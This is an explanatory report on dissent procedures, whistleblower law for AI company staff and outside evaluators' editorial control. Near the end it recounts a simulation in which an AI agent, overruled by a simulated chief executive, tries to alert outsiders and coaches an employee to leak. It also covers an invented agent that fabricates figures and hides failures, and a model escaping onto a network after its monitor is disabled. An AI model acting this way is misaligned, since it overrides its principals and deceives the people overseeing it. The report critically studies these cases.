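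NASA first gave this authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to named specialists. In 2006 it settled on a broader arrangement, in which engineering, safety and medical staff each have a line of authority to headquarters separate from the programme manager's. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or register a formal dissent. If they dissent, both sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, and take the document to the next level of management. The final appeal is to the head of the agency.

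In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both declined to approve the next launch of the shuttle Discovery, because foam could still come off parts of the external tank. Michael Griffin, who headed NASA, heard their objections and overruled them, reasoning that the crew could take shelter in the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. The two men put their objections in writing but did not fight the decision further. Discovery flew safely, but that doesn't prove Griffin was right, just as the earlier cold launches didn't prove that the O-rings were sound. This time, however, the person who accepted the risk knew about the objections.

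### The two procedures at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian reactors. Staff who disagree can file a non-concurrence while a document is still a draft, and a differing professional opinion once the agency has adopted a position. The table gives the rules as they stood before a revision in March 2026.

| | Non-concurrence | Differing professional opinion |
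|---|---|---|
| Who may file | An employee who helped to write or review the draft | Almost any employee or contractor |
| Who reviews it | Managers responsible for the document | A panel, normally of three |
| What the filer gets in writing | A response to the objection | The panel's report, then a decision with reasons |
| Who hears an appeal | Nobody, but the filer may submit a differing professional opinion once the document is issued | The NRC's executive director or the commissioners |
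| What the public sees | Some files | Some files, usually after the case closes |

Non-concurrence is the lighter of the two procedures. According to the NRC, its main purpose is to ensure that managers hear, understand and consider a differing view before they decide. The filer refuses to sign off on the draft and explains why. The managers respond, but they can still issue the document.

A differing professional opinion takes longer and gives the filer more. Under the NRC's (2023) directive, an employee normally has to try informal discussion first, then fill in a form setting out the agency's position, her own view, its importance for safety, and what could happen if the agency ignores it. A manager can file on her behalf if she wants to stay unnamed. The director of the Office of Enforcement, which did not write the disputed document, and a programme manager from that office decide whether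 to accept the filing.

The same two officials then work with the filer and the manager who will make the decision to form the panel. The filer may propose members, and the panel should normally include one of the people she proposes. The chair must be a senior manager or adviser other than the filer's supervisor or that supervisor's boss. Before starting work, the panel agrees a written summary of the issues with the filer, so that it can't replace her question with an easier one.

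The procedure's weak point is that the panel's report is not binding, and the director of the office that produced the disputed document normally makes the decision. The director must explain it in a memorandum detailed enough for an independent reader to follow. If the employee who raised the disagreement is not satisfied with the reasons, she has 15 business days to appeal to the NRC's executive director or, for offices that report directly to the commissioners, to the commissioners. Contractors cannot appeal.

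The commissioners may hear of a case earlier. The programme manager tells them, as appropriate, about a filing that seems to involve an immediate danger or bears on a decision they are about to make. Their assistants also receive summaries of closed cases that are not made public. The filer can ask for publication, but managers decide what to release. Outsiders can also request files under freedom of information law, though this is slow. The NRC (2010) released one file under that law in April 2010, about 18 months after an employee submitted the opinion.

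### Use, fear and the changes of 2026

Staff rarely use either procedure. In Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), Mike King, the NRC's executive director, put the total at about ten cases a year or fewer, compared with thousands of decisions. The low number could mean that informal discussion settles most disagreements or that people are afraid to file.

There is some evidence that NRC staff fear reprisal for raising disagreements. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* quotes the agency's study of reprisals, which drew on a 2015 staff survey. Only 64% of employees believed that they could take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal, and 20% had heard of someone who met a negative reaction in the past year after raising a differing view. The union campaigns on nuclear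 safety and criticises the NRC, but the figures are the agency's. Utility Dive reported a more alarming result from a 2016 survey of people who had filed differing professional opinions, in which all the answers described exclusion from work and missed promotions. The union cautions that those answers could have come from a single person.

These surveys are a decade old, and conditions have changed since. ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear* reports that President Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner in June 2025 after the commissioner had spoken about the agency's independence, and that more than 400 staff have left since Trump took office. ProPublica also reviewed records of a meeting at which an official from another department told colleagues to assume that the NRC would do whatever they told it to. An appeal to the top of an agency is less useful if the people there fear for their own jobs.

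The NRC changed these procedures in March 2026. Congress had told it to keep the effect of a differing opinion on its schedules in proportion to the safety issue at stake, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) had recommended scaling the agency's response in the same way. Non-concurrences used to take 59 business days, and the NRC now aims for 11 to 15. For differing professional opinions, the target fell from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. The agency now rates each filing by its safety importance, refuses to re-examine issues it has already settled, and frees reviewers from other work. Two trial non-concurrences took 7.5 business days on average, but both were of the simpler kind, so they are weak evidence of whether a panel can examine a difficult reactor question in four weeks.

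In a September 2026 letter, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked the NRC's chairman for information about the agency's rewriting of 47 regulations, including the non-concurrences that staff had filed. Congress can request these because the procedure keeps a record of them, unlike objections raised only in conversation.

### What makes a dissent procedure work

The shuttle cases and the NRC's rules point to five features, and most of them were missing on the night before Challenger.

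The gatekeeper must not be able to erase the record. The readiness papers for Challenger's last flight were several inches thick but contained nothing about the O-rings. William Lucas, who directed the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, received Thiokol's fax giving its reasons for launching, without Lund's earlier charts. A written dissent has to stay attached to the decision it disputes, in a system that the manager being challenged can't edit. People should also be able to file one after the meeting, since few will contradict their employer on a call with its biggest customer.

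Someone other than the gatekeeper should choose the reviewers. At Thiokol, four managers reviewed their own engineers' advice after hearing that NASA disliked it, and the commission concluded that they reversed it "to accommodate a major customer". The NRC's panel is much better on this point, although the manager who will decide the case helps select it.

The procedure must set a deadline for answering a disagreement, early enough for the answer to affect the decision. Columbia was in orbit for 16 days, so a reply to Rocha's email three weeks later would have been useless. In the invented company, the accounting agent launches in six weeks. Under the old target of 135 business days, an answer could have arrived about five months after the launch. The new target of 21 business days would leave nearly two weeks before the launch to act on the answer.

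A reasoned reply is valuable mainly because the manager must investigate the concern and justify the decision to write one. If Ham had owed the engineers a written explanation, she would have had to find out who wanted the pictures and why, and then explain why damage to the wing didn't matter. The reply also has to address the danger. OpenAI's executives answered the two employees who warned about monitoring, but according to the published account, their answer was about the release schedule.

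The last feature is notice to a higher body, which can easily fail, as it did before the Challenger launch. Lucas heard at five in the morning that some people at Thiokol had been worried, that the specialists had discussed the matter thoroughly, and that everyone now agreed. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch. The higher body therefore needs the objection in the dissenter's own words, because the people who rejected it will naturally describe it as settled.

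None of these features sets the standard of proof, so a procedure can have all five and still require an engineer to prove that a system will fail. The procedure should state in advance that the dissenter needs to show only a reasonable doubt, and that whoever wants to launch has to answer it.

### What AI companies have

AI companies' published policies mostly deal with misconduct. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, made public in 2024, lets staff report suspected breaches of the law or company rules, anonymously if they wish. Staff use the same channel to report breaches of the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI promises to track and investigate what they report. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, provided an anonymous channel, protection from retaliation and regular updates to the board on serious cases. The frameworks of Google DeepMind and Meta describe no comparable channel.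 California now requires the largest developers to run an anonymous channel for reporting serious dangers and to keep their directors informed.

The NRC sends allegations of fraud or misconduct to its inspector general and reserves the differing professional opinion process for disputes over technical, legal and policy judgements. The AI companies have published policies roughly like the NRC's procedure for reporting misconduct. None of these policies gives an engineer the right to an independent technical review when she thinks a conclusion is wrong but nobody has broken a rule.

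The engineer in the invented company would need such a review, because he and the head of research disagree only about what the agent's false reports mean. Under a procedure with the five features, he would file a page with the logs attached. Two researchers from another team would read it within ten working days, the head of research would answer their report in writing, and the board committee would receive all three documents before the release meeting. Companies may well do something like this informally, but an informal habit is easy to drop when a launch is late, and outsiders can't check it.

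### Speed and the risk of a complaints box

Managers worry that dissent procedures slow urgent work. King said that the NRC had been "pretty slow" to resolve differing views and that many were not very important for safety. A project that has to wait is delayed, but the procedure takes little staff time overall. If three people worked full time for 21 business days on each of ten cases a year, they would spend 630 working days, or roughly three people's time for a year, at an agency with about 2,800 staff (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2020). An AI company that releases models every few weeks might have more disputes per employee, and a shorter deadline would suit it better than no procedure. When a decision is hours away, as at Thiokol, there is no time for a panel, and a right to phone the person who can stop the launch is more useful.

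Rating each filing by importance, as the NRC now does, keeps trivial disputes from taking up months, but it makes whoever assigns the ratings a new gatekeeper. NASA had a system for logging anomalies on every flight and reviewing them at Level II. The booster project did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so no such report reached Aldrich. Someone who rates a dissent as minor can likewise keep it from the higher body. A low rating should therefore shorten the review, but the higher body should still be notified, and someone outside the disputed team should check a sample of the low ratings.

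A more serious objection is that under these procedures the dissenter spends months on forms, the agency thanks her, and the decision stands. The NRC's rules give some support to this objection. While a case is open, only people with a need to know may see the file, and the filer must still carry out the disputed decision. If she settles informally at the start, she withdraws the filing and no panel reports on it. In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's chief inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed an opinion that newly studied faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed. The agency rejected his opinion and then his appeal, and the plant kept running throughout.

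But a procedure in which dissenters usually won would be strange too, since many dissents are mistaken. Boisjoly himself accepted that managers may hear an engineer out and then decide against him. A better test is whether the person with the final say saw the objection and had to answer it. Peck's case passes because the executive director ruled on it and the reasons are public, so seismologists can challenge them. Griffin's 2006 decision also passes. The NRC's critics would have a stronger case if filings almost never changed anything over many years. The agency could show whether that is true by publishing what each filer asked for and what the agency then did.

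## Dismissal, confidentiality and legal protection for staff who disclose

A dissent procedure does little for employees who expect to be dismissed for using it. Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers call this a pretext and believe the company punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside evaluators.

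### The leak investigation

Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper, co-authored by Wang, on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. The paper argued that developers should preserve this working because it gives people a rare view of how AI agents make decisions. Korbak was METR's main technical contact at OpenAI when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report, the researchers' letter credits Wang with the term "pacing", which means slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety work can catch up.

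The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which the Hindustan Times syndicated as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Over the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid designs which hide more of a model's working. Balesni posted a link to it on an internal OpenAI channel and later wrote a similar proposal. He says he discussed his version with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it. Meanwhile, METR had contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs of the attack. Korbak says he wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted app.

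On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. To find the source, OpenAI's security team called in Wang, Korbak, Balesni and some others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their chats with him to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October, the same day the Journal broke the news. Greenblatt denies having given confidential information to The Information.

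On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's directors and, according to Financial Express, to its Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They denied the leak and said that their outside contacts were within the scope of their jobs. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they wanted the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its safety researchers continue to talk openly with researchers elsewhere.

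OpenAI answered the next day in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) prints in full. The company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". It denied that the decisions had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and agreed with the letter that the whole industry should commit to keeping models monitorable. It also told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

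### What the two sides agree on

Neither side disputes that Korbak's job included talking to METR, that some of the researchers used disappearing messages, or that Wang opened an email meant for an executive. They disagree about how to interpret those facts.

| Question | OpenAI | The researchers | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did they share secrets? | They mishandled sensitive information; the company has not published what it was | They never gave OpenAI's confidential information to an outsider | The files and messages that investigators found |
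| Did they break rules on outside contact? | Yes; staff had no approval to use Signal, though that was not the only reason | Contact was part of their work, and Balesni had permission | The written policy and permissions in force that summer |
| Did Wang misuse an executive's inbox? | The access itself was not the problem | She opened one email by mistake, reported it, and had asked for her access to end | Mail logs and her requests to the IT department |
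| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | Breach of trust | Their safety work or their contact with evaluators | How OpenAI treated others who did the same things, and what the decision-makers wrote beforehand |

The two sides' accounts overlap more than the public argument suggests. Korbak says OpenAI told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. Balesni says the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI has said there was more to it, which isn't a denial that those contacts played a part. Much therefore depends on whether the contacts broke a rule that the researchers could have known. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the letter says staff were developing policies in real time during an unprecedented investigation. The company could do much to settle this by publishing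 the policy as it stood in August, which it could do without discussing any individual.

Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. The investigation followed a leak, and all three researchers had already criticised AI companies in public without losing their jobs. thezvi's commentary *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reprints a post in which Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI does and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Other evidence favours the researchers. They have given details that OpenAI could easily contradict if they were false, such as whether Balesni had permission to speak to Greenblatt, while the company's statement gives almost nothing that anyone could check.

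A good test of whether OpenAI's stated reason was a pretext would be how it treated the "others" who went through the same investigation. If colleagues with no record of safety advocacy also used disappearing messages for work and kept their jobs, OpenAI would have to explain the difference. If it dismissed or disciplined them too, the case for a pretext would be much weaker. The deleted messages might have shown a leak or cleared the researchers, but they can no longer be checked.

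Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI on 29 October what the three dismissed researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by 13 November. Three days after that deadline, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. The researchers had worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to withdraw from such partnerships. OpenAI did at least sign, but their other worry, about what employees would dare to tell the assessors, is harder to check.

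California also sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes claims of weak safeguards and misleading promises, but the case may also bring internal documents relevant to the dismissals into court.

### Why secret reasons frighten other people

The dismissals could stop colleagues from raising safety findings even if OpenAI is right and each of the three did something any careful employer would dismiss them for, because the colleagues don't know what the offence was.

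Suppose ten employees talk to an evaluator about safety, and one of them also sends it secret design documents. If the company announces that it dismissed somebody for sending design documents, only the employee who is sending them has a reason to stop. If it says only that somebody mishandled sensitive information, all ten have a reason to stop talking to the evaluator. Those who know the dismissed person as careful and honest will probably be the most frightened, because they will conclude that care and honesty did not protect that person.

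There is some evidence of this at OpenAI, but it comes from the dismissed researchers, who are not neutral witnesses. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang as fearing that employees will not dare to tell auditors "what's really going on". Employees who are afraid to speak are unlikely to confirm these accounts under their own names.

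A company may have honest reasons for silence. It may owe former employees privacy, expect a lawsuit, or be unable to describe a secret without revealing it. thezvi grants this, but points out that OpenAI would say it supported open dialogue whether or not it did, so its agreement with the letter is not reassuring. Visibly promoting the people who keep raising awkward findings would be better evidence, because it demands more of the company than a statement does.

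A company can also benefit from being vague about why it dismissed someone. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher, over an alleged leak. He says the company told him specifically that he had shared a brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that the document was harmless. People could then judge the reason for themselves, and thezvi thinks it made OpenAI look worse. After an experience like this, a company may well say less next time.

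But even a specific reason for a dismissal may fail to persuade people. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) mentions a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a risky product launch. The company cited sexual discrimination against a male employee and said her objections played no part. She denies the discrimination, and outsiders have no way to tell which account is true.

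A better remedy is an independent review. The board's Safety and Security Committee could examine the evidence against the three researchers, hear their side, and say publicly whether their safety work had contributed to the decision, without revealing the secret or the private details. People would still have to trust the committee, but unlike the managers who made the decision, its members would not be judging their own conduct.

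### Who decides what is confidential

There are still reasons not to let each employee decide alone what may leave the company. A large developer has thousands of staff, and if any of them can disclose alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. An engineer may not know that a harmless-looking detail completes something a rival already has, or that a log contains a customer's data. Spying is also a concern. The Free Press Journal reports that, weeks before the dismissals, police arrested a Saudi national accused of bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms.

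The Astra leak shows that even safety can be a reason for secrecy. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called The Information's report "confused" but worried that it could start a race towards models that nobody can monitor. If a hidden way of reasoning makes a model stronger, warning people about it also gives other developers a reason to adopt it. Anthropic evidently considers model designs especially sensitive too. When it gave METR access similar to an employee's in October, it told staff to share information with METR but excluded some categories, including model architectures.

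This covers the subject Balesni was worried about, because "the new design makes the model's reasoning harder to read" is both a safety finding and a fact about the design. Balesni says he took the secrets out of his proposal and checked with his managers. If an employee can do all that and still lose his job for it, there may be no safe way to consult an outsider about the problem. The company's complaint is much stronger if he left in a detail that mattered, but only OpenAI and the people who saw the document can say whether he did.

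Korbak calls Signal's disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and they do protect a conversation if somebody steals the phone. They also destroy the record of what left the company, which an employer has good reason to keep. A secure channel that kept this record would also have protected the researchers, who could now point to what they had written.

The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. The November agreements partly do this. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Apollo Research, one of the four assessors, may discuss confidential matters only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised, and a record must be kept of formal conversations. Authorised employees now know that they may speak. But whoever chooses them has considerable control over what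 Apollo hears, and an employee with bad news may not want a record of the conversation.

An AI agent with access to company files could face the same choice as an employee. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *'This is AI out of control'* (2026) describes a simulation that Anthropic published in July 2026, in which the model Claude Opus 4.5 acted as an assistant called Atlas inside a fictional Anthropic safety team. Its instructions included doing the right thing "even when it's hard". Atlas found signs that an upcoming model had failed a safety test and emailed a simulated version of the chief executive, who replied that he had seen the evidence and would proceed. Atlas wrote that it respected his decision, but then tried to alert outside researchers. When that failed, it gave the evidence to a junior employee and coached her in leaking it. Maury Shenk, who runs another AI alignment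 company, warned that researchers can build such a scenario to produce a particular outcome, so the result is weak evidence of what an agent would do in a real office. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, asked who would be accountable for a leak that nobody had told the agent to make. His question seems a decisive objection to letting an agent choose its own recipients after a person has refused, especially as somebody could feed it false evidence and every copy of the model might react alike. A company could still use software to bypass a gatekeeper by having it automatically send every failed safety test to the board committee, because people would have chosen the trigger and the recipient in advance and would be accountable for both.

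### OpenAI's exit terms and the Right to Warn

In 2024 there was a dispute over what former OpenAI staff could say about the company. OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to disparage it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Such a promise goes further than a confidentiality agreement, which covers confidential information. Someone who has made it can't call the company reckless, even if all their evidence is already public.

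Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali and colleagues put the shares he risked at nearly $2 million. The departures of the two leaders of OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman systems made the news the following month, and Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight recent leavers known for their concern about safety. After press coverage of the exit terms, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's vested shares and released former staff from the promise unless it bound both sides. Kokotajlo could criticise the company only because he had been prepared to lose the money, a risk most people with a mortgage would not have taken.

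In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them, because those laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms that cover risk, support open criticism, and set up an anonymous way to warn the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They also wanted protection for employees who publicly disclose confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. The letter accepted that companies need to protect trade secrets, and that staff should first use an adequate anonymous route if one exists.

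### California's law

California was the first American state to pass protections for the staff of frontier AI developers. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The act applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

The act protects "covered employees", meaning those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. The definition excludes contractors and employees in other roles, such as a salesperson who sees an alarming test result.

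A covered employee may report a developer if she has reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act. The act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. The second ground for reporting may prove more useful, because the act requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. An employee who can show that the company skipped a test it had promised doesn't have to prove that this created a catastrophic risk.

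She may take her report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The company may not punish her for reporting, and no policy or contract can forbid her from doing so. If she sues, she has to show that her report was probably a contributing factor in the company's decision. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have made the same decision for legitimate reasons even without the report.

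Developers with revenue above $500 million a year must also run an anonymous internal channel. An employee who uses it gets monthly updates on the investigation, and the company's officers and directors, except any she accuses, see the reports and responses at least once a quarter. The channel lets her concern reach the board without a gatekeeper's approval, but slowly. In the invented company, the accounting agent launches in six weeks, and the next quarterly report could be three months away.

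The engineer who tested that agent might not be able to use the channel anyway. The agent's made-up figures could cost clients money, but they are very unlikely to cause $1 billion in damage in one of the ways SB 53 lists. Unless the company had broken a promise in its framework, he would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected illegality. That law might protect him if the company were advertising the agent as reliable while knowing it wasn't, but probably not if the company were simply saying nothing.

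Whether SB 53 could help the three OpenAI researchers depends on why they were dismissed, which is disputed. Balesni says he took his concerns about hidden reasoning to a board member and a senior executive. If OpenAI dismissed him for that, and he reasonably believed that the problem posed a danger as large as the act requires, he could argue that the act protected him. If it dismissed him for what he told Greenblatt, the act would probably not protect him, since Greenblatt was neither an official nor a colleague. A lawsuit would at least make OpenAI give its reasons to a court.

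SB 53 would have done little for Kokotajlo, who wanted to criticise the company in public. It stops a company from using a contract to block reports to the attorney general, but it does not affect most other agreements to stay silent.

### Europe's rules

The EU's AI Act relies on the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to protect people who report breaches, and that protection has applied since 2 August 2026. It covers far more people than California's law does, including contractors, job applicants, former staff, shareholders and colleagues who help the person reporting.

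The report must concern a breach of the law; a danger alone is not enough. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure, so a company that knows of a grave risk and does nothing may be in breach. The accounting agent could still fall outside these duties because its errors are too small to count as a systemic risk.

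An employee may report inside the company or go straight to an authority. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. If the employee then suffers harm at work and goes to court, the law presumes that the employer retaliated unless the employer proves otherwise. In California, by contrast, the employee must first show that the report contributed to the employer's decision.

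The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online tool for whistleblower reports in November 2025. People can submit reports in any official EU language and answer the office's follow-up questions through a secure inbox, all without giving their names. Someone in San Francisco can also send a report, but European law probably could not protect her from dismissal there.

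### The American bill

No US federal law yet protects AI company staff specifically. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover warnings about a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even where nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues point out that government employees have had a similar standard for decades, and that courts haven't required a catastrophe before applying it. They think this standard suits uncertain risks better than California's threshold does. The bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force whistleblower disputes into private arbitration.

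The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried in late September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and that it was still pending on 5 November. He and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly the same text in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. If neither passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the legislation.

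Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could override parts of California's SB 53. Politico has reported that a revised version of this broader bill on advanced AI would override only state AI laws that are less strict than its own terms, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). SB 53 would then lose only the parts that counted as less strict.

### Telling the same fact to different people

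Suppose a safety engineer at a large AI developer learns that the company switched off the monitor on its strongest model during a cyberattack test, even though its published framework promises to keep the monitor on. The model reached an outside network. She has the logs and can report what happened to a regulator, a private evaluator or a journalist.

| She tells | SB 53, if she works in California | EU law, if she works in Europe | The US bill, if it passes |
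|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator | Protected, if it is the attorney general or a federal authority | Protected | Protected |
| A private evaluator | Not protected, though her company may permit it | Not protected, unless the evaluator runs the company's reporting channel | Not protected |
| A journalist | Not protected | Protected under certain conditions | Not protected |

The regulator is the safest place for staff to report everywhere. In California, an employee can report a breach of the framework without estimating how many people the model might have hurt, and a confidentiality agreement doesn't bar the report.

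If she goes to a journalist in California, the company can dismiss her and perhaps sue her for breaking that agreement. In Europe the law may protect her if she first reported to an authority and it didn't take appropriate action in time. She may also go public at once if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent or manifest danger, or that the authority would not deal with the breach because, for example, someone might destroy the evidence. A model loose on an outside network may well count as an imminent or manifest danger, but she would risk her job if a court disagreed.

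The private evaluator might understand the logs in an afternoon. If the company has authorised an employee to discuss monitoring with the evaluator, she breaks no rule by showing it the logs. But her protection then depends on her employer's permission, and the employer may later claim she exceeded it. Korbak says something close to this happened to him.

An employee may have the least legal protection when she discloses a finding to the recipient best able to judge it, such as an outside evaluator. The Right to Warn letter asked for a way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and an independent expert organisation, but SB 53 covers only the first two. A legislature could add approved evaluators as protected recipients and require them to keep trade secrets confidential. Until one does, a company can write the same protection into its contract with an evaluator by naming the subjects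 any employee may discuss and promising not to punish anyone who stays within them.

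## Outside evaluators and control of the published report

A developer's contract with an outside evaluator can give a safety finding a route to the public that no manager inside the company controls. For that route to exist, the evaluator needs enough access to make the finding, editorial control over its report (the final say over its conclusions and wording), and freedom from reprisal after publishing it.

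Suppose the invented company invites an evaluator to examine its accounting agent. If the evaluator sees only the agent's finished reports and not the logs, it can't tell that 39 of 60 contain made-up figures. If it gets the logs but the company has the final say over wording, the company can still change "concealed its failure in 65% of impossible tasks" to "sometimes reports completion too early". Even if the evaluator has the logs and the final say, it may choose the milder wording unasked if it expects the company to sue it or drop it after a harsh report.

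### The terms of an engagement

The person who chooses what an outside evaluator tests can largely determine the result. The head of research could ask the evaluator to test only whether hidden text in an invoice can still redirect a payment, a flaw that her engineers have just repaired. The evaluator tests this honestly, finds that the attack now fails, and publishes a clean report. Nobody has checked whether the agent makes up figures, but customers will probably trust it more than if no outsider had tested it. Similarly, Charnock and colleagues warn that a company that commissions assessments one at a time may do so mainly when it expects good news. One alternative they discuss is to agree in advance on events that trigger a review, such as a serious incident or the failure of a safety control. This would still depend on the company reporting the event, since it would be the first to learn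 of it.

Evaluators can't list everything they need before they have seen the company's systems, so the right to ask for more matters as much as the access they start with. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the company grant requests for relevant information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with the evaluator. Short evaluation periods also restrict access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week in 2025 to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. A team that first has to learn how a company monitors its own agents needs longer than that.

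Payment is the most obvious threat to independence and perhaps the easiest to write rules about. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has set minimum conditions for credible assessments. It says evaluators should avoid significant commercial ties to the company and payments that depend on the outcome, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and keep full editorial control. A fixed fee agreed beforehand meets the condition about outcomes, but the hope of being hired again may still weaken the evaluator's independence.

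Confidentiality terms protect a company's methods as well as its reputation. An evaluator that works with several rivals could reveal one company's methods to another or have them stolen. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and ran up charges on it. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a system that METR had exposed by mistake. METR called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. Companies therefore have good reason to require evaluators to use company laptops and follow rules about notes.

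But confidentiality can also hide how a text changed. In a review of OpenAI's safety testing for its gpt-oss models, METR (2025) originally mentioned differences between a published paper and an earlier draft, to show how OpenAI had followed up one of METR's recommendations. OpenAI considers such drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the reference. METR did so and says its conclusions stayed the same. Still, comparing drafts is one of the few ways an outsider can tell whether a conclusion has been softened.

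A redaction right lets the company remove specified kinds of sensitive information, and it can be narrow or wide. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that a developer may remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" is a broad category, since news that an agent makes up figures would hurt the agent's sales, so it matters a great deal who settles disagreements over redactions. Many redactions are harmless. Sato, of METR, listed what METR had removed from its public report on GPT-5: details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato said these removals did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, but thought this kind of company review was reasonable only because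 nobody intended the report as formal oversight.

Readers can't tell how much a redaction matters without seeing what was removed, so the evaluator can add a statement on whether the redactions are material, meaning that they matter to its conclusions. If the invented company struck out the figure of 39, the evaluator could write, without revealing the figure, that the company had removed important evidence. This works only if the company can't strike out the statement as well.

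Such a statement also covers only what was in the draft, and a company that leaves material out from the start has less to redact. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions. But that part relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal test suites and a survey of model use, and METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

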